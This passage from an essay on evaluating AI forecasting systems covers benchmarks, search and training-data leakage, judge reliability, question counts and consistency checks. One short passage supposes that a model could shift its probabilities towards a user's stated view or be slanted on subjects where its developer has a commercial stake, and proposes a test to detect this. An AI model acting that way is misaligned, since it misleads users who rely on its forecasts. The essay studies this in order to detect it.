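| Best AI system (from Cassi AI) | 76.6 |

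The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) finds no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Members of the public are well behind. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

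The comparison with superforecasters is less reliable than the table suggests. Their forecasts all come from one round in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the AI systems answered different questions, and that with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but both points are correct. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

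Scores can also change when forecasts don't. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, with no change in their forecasts, because the market's average error, which is part of everyone's score, rose as new questions resolved. An organiser should therefore compare only scores from the same day.

Dominus added the row for copying the price. Forecasters see a recent market price with each question, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying that price. Whenever a question comes with a good forecast, the organiser should publish the score for copying that forecast.

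Metaculus, a forecasting platform, made a fairer comparison in its FutureEval tournament in early 2026, because people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. On 99 questions, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, after three seasons of bot development, the bots had been 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup that September, for the first time.

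The leading entries are specialised systems that search widely and often combine several models. Tao and colleagues gave single models the same recorded search results and tested them on 144 questions from prediction markets. Four models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, where lower is better, compared with 0.176 for the market price. Without search results, all four scored worse than they would have by always answering 0.5.

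Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. An organiser who wants to compare models should therefore give them all the same search results. Otherwise, the test compares combinations of model and search service, which is fine if that's what the organiser wants to know.

Raw Brier scores from different benchmarks can't be compared, because some benchmarks include more questions with near-certain answers. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, whereas half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Live tests tend to use questions that resolve quickly. ForecastGym's questions all closed within 14 days, but an effect of the minimum wage might take years to appear.

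### How answers leak

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many organisers use past events and tell the search tool to return only pages from before each event. Tao and colleagues measured how badly this can fail. They had recorded search results while their questions were open, then repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with each service's date filter switched on:

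| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results), searched afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The same model looks almost three times as accurate with Exa's filtered results as with the recorded ones. One reason is that websites rewrite old pages. A preview of a football match can become a report of the result and keep its original date. Many pages also have no date, and Exa's filter let those through. (The 10% for the recorded results consists mostly of outcomes that were already public and mistakes by the model that checked for leaks.)

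Pages can leak information without stating the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article is relevant to that date only because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a company closed in 2024, few news articles from 2025 mention it, so someone who writes questions from those articles won't ask about its 2025 sales. A system could then guess that any company in the test survived. Writing the questions before the outcomes are known prevents this.

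To check for leakage from training data, the organiser can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its cutoff date. *CGBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about clinical genetics, did this for one of its tasks and reports that GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.39 on older items to 0.27 on newer ones. The newer figure has a margin of error of 0.11, so the drop could be chance, and the newer items may also be harder.

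### Results of experiments

Experiments can settle questions about cause and effect that events usually can't. The organiser describes an experiment's design to the AI system, asks it to predict the result, and compares the prediction with what the researchers found. The result must be unpublished or newer than the system's training data.

BrainBench, an early test by Luo and colleagues (2024), paired abstracts of neuroscience papers with copies in which the result had been altered. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. But people who knew the result had written the rest of each abstract, so the wording could contain clues. Around the same time, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. A high correlation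 shows that a model can tell large effects from small ones, but it would be just as high if every prediction were doubled.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tests the size of the predictions as well. She collected economics studies whose authors had registered a plan in advance and first released results in 2026, nearly all of them randomised experiments. Language models turned the plans into questions without seeing the results. Vivalt then had six models predict the effects, with no access to the web. (One of the six, GPT-6 Astra, had also reviewed the questions.) Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so that she could compare, say, earnings with test scores. These are the average squared errors on the 21 papers released since May:

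| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half an hour if weekly working hours have a standard deviation of ten hours. Some of the measured error comes from sampling error in the published effects rather than from the model. Subtracting this sampling error where possible lowers the mean squared error to about 0.015.

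This test is the closest of those described here to the minimum-wage question, because language models must predict the size of an economic intervention's effect. But it covers only what researchers chose to report. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, of which Vivalt could match 5,307 to a published result, and 1,459 passed all her checks. A few papers also account for much of the error.

Vivalt took unusual care to guard against leakage. She gave each model only papers that came out after its training cutoff, dropped papers whose findings had already appeared in some form, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged no results from the remaining papers but did flag some from the dropped ones, which suggests that the check can work.

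The results are much weaker in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which of their predictions to trust, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the result to be. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The questions are also going out of date, because GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025 and may include the answers.

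Using unpublished experiments avoids that problem but takes far more work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of a set of new ideas for improving language models. In 21 of 33 cases, the prediction system correctly judged whether an idea would beat the standard method. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most new ideas fail, always predicting that the standard method will win might score higher than the system did, so the organiser should report that score too.

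Some systems predict an experiment's result by simulating each participant's answers. The organiser should score the predicted effect, not the simulated answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that methods with similar accuracy on individual answers could differ widely on the effect, and that tuning a prompt to match individuals better made the effect estimates worse. An effect is a small difference between two averages, so a model can predict every person's answer closely and still get the direction of the effect wrong.

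### Replications

Instead of a new experiment, the organiser can ask whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study. For the minimum wage, the question could be whether a second team using the same method on newer data will also find that teenage employment fell.

Dreber and colleagues (2015) let psychologists trade on the outcomes of 41 replications in a prediction market. Market prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes, while the traders' survey answers correctly predicted 58%. Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time, which is better than the survey but ten points worse than the market.

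Questions about whether a finding will replicate usually fail because they don't define success clearly. The replications came from a large project by the Open Science Collaboration, which reported several measures of success. The share of findings that held up was 36% when success meant a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 47% when it meant that the new study's 95% confidence interval contained the original effect. The organiser has to pick one definition and a minimum sample size before anyone makes a forecast. The sample size matters because a small replication can miss a real effect, and a system that correctly expected the effect to be real would then lose marks.

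A successful replication doesn't settle the underlying dispute. If comparing State X with its neighbour is a biased method, a second team that uses it will probably find the same misleading fall. A question about replication is therefore a good substitute when the experts disagree about whether a result was a fluke, but not when they disagree about the method.

AI systems' training data may also cover famous replications, so the organiser should use replications that haven't finished yet. These can be scarce, because replicating a study often takes as much work as the original.

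### Past disputes that evidence has settled

In 2001, many doctors believed that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after the menopause, because women who took it had fewer heart attacks. Others suspected that those women were healthier to begin with. In 2002, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women found that a common form of the therapy slightly raised the risk. An organiser could give an AI system the studies available in 2001 and ask for the probability that a large trial would find a benefit.

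This is the only substitute that uses real expert disputes and has answers available immediately. But any modern model has been trained on text about the trial. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date fails, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The paper's alternative, TimeSPEC, breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims, looks for a dated source for each and lets the final answer use only claims that pass. This catches later facts that the model states openly, but it may not catch a model that learned the answer in training and picks the old studies that support it.

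Some forecasting companies test their systems on past questions by supplying snapshots of old data. A snapshot controls what the system reads during the test but doesn't remove what it learned in training, although the *Hindustan Times* article describes this method as wiping the system's memory. A cleaner solution would be a model trained only on text from before the dispute ended, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the dream set-up for testing long-term forecasts. Such a model would have far less text to learn from, so its results might not apply to current systems.

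Choosing the disputes is difficult too. People remember cases like hormone therapy because the trial overturned the common view. If the organiser picks well-known cases, a system that always disagrees with the majority of experts will score higher than it deserves. It would be fairer to take every large trial that began in a given year and then check which ones addressed a dispute.

A single case is also weak evidence of a system's judgment, since a careful reader in 2001 might have expected a benefit. Measuring calibration requires many such questions.

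### Answers computed from data

An organiser who doesn't want to wait for events can ask questions whose answers can be calculated from existing data. For example, a program could calculate how much teenage employment changed in each state that raised its minimum wage in the past decade. The answer would be exact, but it wouldn't show why employment changed.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, built a test like this for solar cells made from perovskites, a class of crystals. Programs computed the answers to 755 questions from a database of 45,441 records of experimental cells. The questions covered quantities such as the median efficiency of a type of cell or the number of papers that passed a threshold. Each type of question had its own tolerance. A median had to be within 5% of the computed value, and a count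 had to be exact.

Six systems, all using the same small language model with different search methods, gave 4,530 written answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Han and colleagues then asked three language models, including Qwen3-14B, which had written the answers, to grade them with and without the computed reference:

| Judge | What the judge saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
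|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 84.9% of the answers correctly. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right on 79.6%, so Claude's kappa was only 0.557.

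The retrieved passages barely helped, because a judge can't check a median over hundreds of papers by reading eight extracts. Even with the passages, Claude accepted 30% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper. A paper may report a record cell, a comparison cell and several early attempts, and the extract may not make clear which one a figure describes.

These errors did not show in the overall score. With the retrieved passages, Claude estimated that 20.8% of the answers were correct, which was almost exactly the true figure because it accepted nearly as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones. Without the reference, Qwen3-14B ranked the worst system first, a system that had no search and was right 4.2% of the time.

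The most accurate system could query the database directly, and its mistakes were the hardest to spot. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when shown only the question and answer, and 26.0% when also shown the queries. With the queries, it caught errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median. The judges couldn't run their own queries, and would probably have done better if they could.

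A computed answer can still be wrong if the data or definitions behind it are wrong. Han and colleagues found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies. At least seven came from papers on cells for indoor light, where efficiency figures aren't comparable with those for sunlight. Six of the 755 answers depended on the 13 records, and removing those six answers barely changed the results. The questions and answers aren't public, partly for copyright reasons. This helps keep them out of training data but prevents others from checking the answers.

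The study shows that where a number can be computed, the organiser should compute it and give it to the judge. In a written answer about the minimum wage, this would apply to claims such as "teenage employment fell by 2% between 2023 and 2025". The study doesn't show that calculation can settle a dispute about causes.

### How many questions a test needs

Whichever substitute the organiser chooses, the test must be large enough to separate the systems. Suppose two systems answer the same questions, and their average Brier scores differ by 0.01. On any one question, the difference between them varies much more, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. With $n$ independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends $1.96 \times 0.15/\sqrt{n}$ on each side. It just excludes zero when

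$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 860.$$

Even this is optimistic, because if the true difference is 0.01, the measured difference will fall below 0.01 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An organiser needs about 1,770 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01, and a quarter as many for a difference of 0.02.

These numbers explain some of the ties in current benchmarks. With ForecastGym's 144 questions and the same standard deviation, two models' scores would have to differ by about 0.025 to be distinguishable, but three of its four main models were within 0.003 of each other.

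Giving both systems the same questions matters a great deal. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives experts' average Brier score on 157 questions with a standard error of 0.0189, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 per question. Much of that variation comes from differences in question difficulty, which cancel out when both systems answer the same questions. If they answered separate sets with this spread, each system would need about 4,300 questions to establish a difference of 0.01 in average score.

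The organiser should compare means rather than medians, because a median ignores a system's worst mistakes. The same paper concludes that the experts did far better than OpenAI's o3, but it compares the experts' median score of 0.0225 with a score of 0.1352 for o3 that appears to be a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score.

The 860 questions also have to be independent. As with seed questions, one surprise can determine the answers to several questions about the same event, and Tao and colleagues allowed only one question per event. Section 4's formula for panel size also applies to questions. If they come in groups of five and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the organiser needs 2.2 times as many, or about 1,900.

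Vivalt's newest sample has 862 questions from only 21 papers, or about 41 per paper. If the differences between two models' scores had a correlation of 0.1 within each paper, those 862 questions would give about as much precision as 170 independent ones. Adding papers would improve precision much more than adding questions about the same papers.

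## Whether results on settled questions carry over to disputed ones

Suppose an AI system has a good record on event forecasts and the results of new experiments. It now gives a probability of 0.7 that the rise in State X's minimum wage cut teenage employment by more than 1%, while the panel's linear pool is 0.56. Should the organiser trust the system more than the panel? The case for doing so has three premises:

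1. The system does well on checkable questions.
2. Disputed questions call on the same abilities.
3. Nothing else that affects the answers differs between the two kinds of question.

Weighting economists by their answers to seed questions relies on the same argument. The tests in section 9 can establish the first premise but not the other two.

### Are the abilities the same?

Some abilities, such as reading a results table or starting from a base rate, clearly help with both checkable and disputed questions. But checkable questions are often narrower and closer in time. A system can forecast next year's employment figures by extending the recent trend, but to judge how a wage rise affected employment, it has to decide whether a neighbouring state is a fair comparison. No official figure will ever show whether it decided correctly.

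*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) includes a few questions that come close to this. Seven current models were given a table of batteries that technicians had charged slowly or quickly, and had to work out how well the batteries would have lasted if all had been charged slowly. The prompt stated that the production line was the only factor that had affected both the choice of charging and the result. Apart from two slips on one item, the models got these calculations essentially right. Economists on both sides of the minimum-wage dispute could do the same calculation, but they disagree about which factors to adjust for, which the prompt had already specified for the batteries.

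Potash also gave the models other kinds of evidence, sometimes with exact numbers and sometimes in words such as "usually". The models' average error was 0.09 in log-odds with numbers and 0.69 with words. Near an even chance, those errors amount to 2 and 17 percentage points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since a model can reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number from the one Potash had in mind, but the same problem arises in real disputes, where evidence rarely comes with exact numbers.

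A system can also learn to predict what a field publishes instead of what is true. If comparisons with neighbouring states are biased, a system scores best on the next such study by predicting the same misleading result. The randomised experiments in Vivalt's test largely avoid this problem because randomisation creates a fair comparison group, so they don't test whether a system can recognise a biased comparison.

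### Does anything else differ?

Models may be trained differently on settled and disputed questions. A developer can reward a model for answering a settled question correctly, but on a disputed question the reward has to come from people or a reward model. The bias against hedging described in section 7 could therefore do more harm on disputed questions.

Political and commercial pressure may also affect only the disputed questions. Few people would object to a forecast of State X's employment figures, but many would object to a claim about how the minimum wage affected employment there. AI companies also have a financial interest in some disputes, such as whether AI is putting young people out of work. A model could be slanted on these subjects and still have an excellent forecasting record.

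The organiser can look for such a slant by asking the minimum-wage question twice, once for a user who supports the rise and once for a user who opposes it. The model should give the same probability both times. This test would catch a model that shifts its answers towards the user's view, but not one that has the same slant for every user.

### Evidence from people

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophes by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had known answers, so the institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run.

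The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on settled short-run questions and their forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Listening only to the best short-run forecasters would therefore not have settled the dispute about these risks, because their forecasts were much like those of the worst.

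This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody yet knows whose forecasts for 2100 are right. With only 38 questions, the measure of each person's skill is also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

Two other results are more of a problem for the claim that the abilities are the same. Individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule would also be right about human extinction every year until the year it happened, so its good record is not evidence of how large the risk is.

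Accuracy also varied by subject. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but on four measures of AI progress the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The overall scores would therefore have been a poor guide to whom to ask about AI. The superforecasters came closer on the cost of green hydrogen in 2024, with a median forecast of $4.50 per kilogram, compared with $3.50 for the experts. The actual cost was $7.50. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

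### Checking a system's answers against each other

A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. It needs no reference answer, so the organiser can use it on the disputed question itself. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.7 that the rise cut teenage employment by more than 1%, and in a separate session gives 0.45 that it didn't. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.15, so at least one is wrong, whatever happened in State X.

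One way to measure the inconsistency is to treat the probabilities as prices. A trader could sell the system a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the rise cut employment by that much, and another for 45 cents that pays $1 if it didn't. The trader collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way. Bets that guarantee a profit are called a *Dutch book*, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that they are possible exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Here it is 15 cents on two $1 bets, or 0.075. Lowering both probabilities by the same amount, to 0.625 and 0.375, makes them consistent.

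For the minimum wage, an organiser could run these checks:

| Check | What the organiser asks | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Was the fall more than 1%? Was it not? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words | The probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | Was the fall more than 2%? More than 1%? | The first probability is no higher than the second |
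| Conditional probability | Is the neighbour a fair comparison? How likely is the fall if it is, and if it isn't? | The parts combine to give the direct answer |
| Order of evidence | The same question, with the two studies in either order | The probabilities are equal |

For the conditional check, suppose the system gives 0.6 that the neighbour is a fair comparison, 0.8 that employment fell by more than 1% if it is, and 0.3 if it isn't. The direct answer should then be

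$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60,$$

but the system answered 0.7.

The organiser should ask each question in a separate session. When Andrews and Sarkar put 14 related questions to one model in a single prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Grouping questions this way may improve the answers, but it hides how the model behaves when users ask one question at a time.

### What the checks have found

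In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this approach for systems whose answers people can't verify. They tested two OpenAI models on questions about the future and counted violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, they counted a violation when the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

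| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probability | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better on the simple checks but hardly better on conditional probability.

They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to the game. Yet doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A system with an excellent overall record can therefore still make a few serious mistakes, and its answer to a disputed question might be one of them.

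Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They ran ten checks on eight models, with different prompts, and compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Violations of one conditional-probability check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so it did not reliably predict accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be better at everything, which would produce some of this correlation by itself.

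Newer models do well on the simplest checks. In Potash's test, all seven models gave probabilities for a set of alternatives that typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. In a harder check, similar to the example about the neighbouring state, Potash first asked for the probability of a claim directly. Potash then asked for the probability of each possibility for a hidden factor, such as whether a news source was careful, and the probability of the claim under each. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities calculated from these parts by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points near an even chance.

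Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's were more likely to persist, and asking again would not remove them.

Within every model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the average error of those with small gaps. This is partly because two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning about a disputed question, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. The estimate combined from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

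Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that a model's consistency on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their 15 models, for the probability that a stock's return on one day would fall in a given range. The guaranteed profit, which measures inconsistency, averaged 0.0021 per dollar staked for the next trading day. For days two, five or ten years away, it averaged between 0.0070 and 0.0080, three to four times as much. However, the prompts for the distant dates also contained extra conditions about the stock still being listed, which may explain some of the difference.

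Irrelevant remarks also made this model less consistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. One of the worst was a user saying that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. An organiser should ask a disputed question both with and without such remarks.

The order of evidence can also affect a model's judgment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment that placed the same piece of scientific evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, the rest of which were neutral text. The model with the best Brier score elsewhere in the study was the most affected by position. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judging a court case became much less likely to convict when weak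 evidence followed strong evidence, even when told to update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, check how a model's view changes while it reasons. If new evidence drives the changes, nobody should be able to predict them from the starting probability. He and colleagues therefore fit

$$\text{change in probability} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{starting probability}$$

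over many questions. The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to reason its way further towards whatever it thought at first. He and colleagues found positive slopes across forecasts, reviews of scientific papers and value-laden questions, and the models with this habit were less accurate where answers were known. Forecasting was one of the worst areas, so a model's behaviour isn't always better on checkable questions. The method needs a set of questions, so it can test how a system handles disputes in general but not its answer to one of them.

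### Why a consistent system can still be wrong

A system that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and so does one that is certain of something absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

Consistency checks also can't show which expert is right. Economist A, at 0.9, and economist E, at 0.2, could both pass every check in the table, because each may have a complete and consistent view of how labour markets work. In Potash's test, where the correct probabilities were known, even answers with almost no gap were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. That is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near an even chance.

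Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers until no combination of bets against them could guarantee a profit. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. The organiser should report failures next to the answers they concern, but should not add a consistency bonus to the main score, because developers could earn it without improving the answers.

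### Tests borrowed from surveys about value

Economists have long had to judge answers they can't check. To find out what cleaner rivers are worth, they ask people whether they would vote for a clean-up that raised their taxes by a given amount, and no market price shows whether the replies are right. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes using the tests developed for these surveys on AI systems. The most useful test is whether answers respond to factors that should matter and not to those that shouldn't.

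One study tested six models with a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for an improvement at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year. Support should fall as the tax rises, but Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the family's income was $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often failed a subtler test. In five of eight comparisons, they valued an improvement to a whole region less than the same improvement to one local area within it.

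Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every such test that could be scored, but the values implied by their votes were about four and six times the human averages, respectively. The human answers are uncertain too, so no one can tell whether the models' values are wrong.

Alexander and Kling designed the framework for questions with no correct answer, so it only partly fits disputed factual questions. Their main tests come from economic theory that few people contest, but the dispute over the minimum wage is partly about the theory itself. A test that required a system to predict more job losses from a bigger rise would penalise the view, held by some economists, that a moderate rise can increase employment where employers have the power to hold wages down. A safer test would vary the evidence. The organiser could invent two studies that differ only in sample size and check that the one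 with 10,000 workers moves the system's probability at least as far as the one with 100.

Factual questions also have an advantage over questions of value, because the truth sometimes comes out.

### A direct test

None of these studies follows an AI system's answers from a live dispute to its resolution, so none of them tests carry-over directly. An organiser could do so as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred current disputes, favouring those where a large trial or other decisive study is under way. Ask experts on both sides to agree beforehand on what result would settle each one.
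2. Pair each dispute with several checkable questions from the same field that will resolve within a year.
3. Put all the questions to many AI systems and to a panel, and run the consistency checks as well. Publish a dated record of every answer, with the exact version of each system.
4. Score the checkable questions as they resolve, and the disputes if and when they are settled.

The study would mainly test whether the systems that did best on the checkable questions also did best on the disputes, and whether their probabilities were as well calibrated there. It would also test whether consistency predicted accuracy on the disputes.

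The organiser would have to wait years for enough disputes to be settled. If 30 of 200 were settled within five years, two systems' average Brier scores would have to differ by about 0.05 to be distinguishable, given the spread assumed in section 9. Serious overconfidence would be easier to detect. If a system gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer it favours in each of the 30 disputes, and those probabilities are accurate, about 24 of the answers should turn out to be right. If the disputes are also independent, 18 or fewer would be right only about 1% of the time.

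By then, newer systems will have replaced the ones in the study. The relationship between the two kinds of score may outlast any system's results, and the organiser can check whether it does by adding new systems each year and asking them about the disputes that are still open.

The disputes that get settled will probably be the easier ones, so systems that do well on them might not do well on the rest. To test for this, the experts could estimate at the start how likely each dispute is to be settled within five years. If the systems do worse on the settled disputes that the experts had thought least likely to be settled, the organiser should expect them to do worse still on those that remain open.
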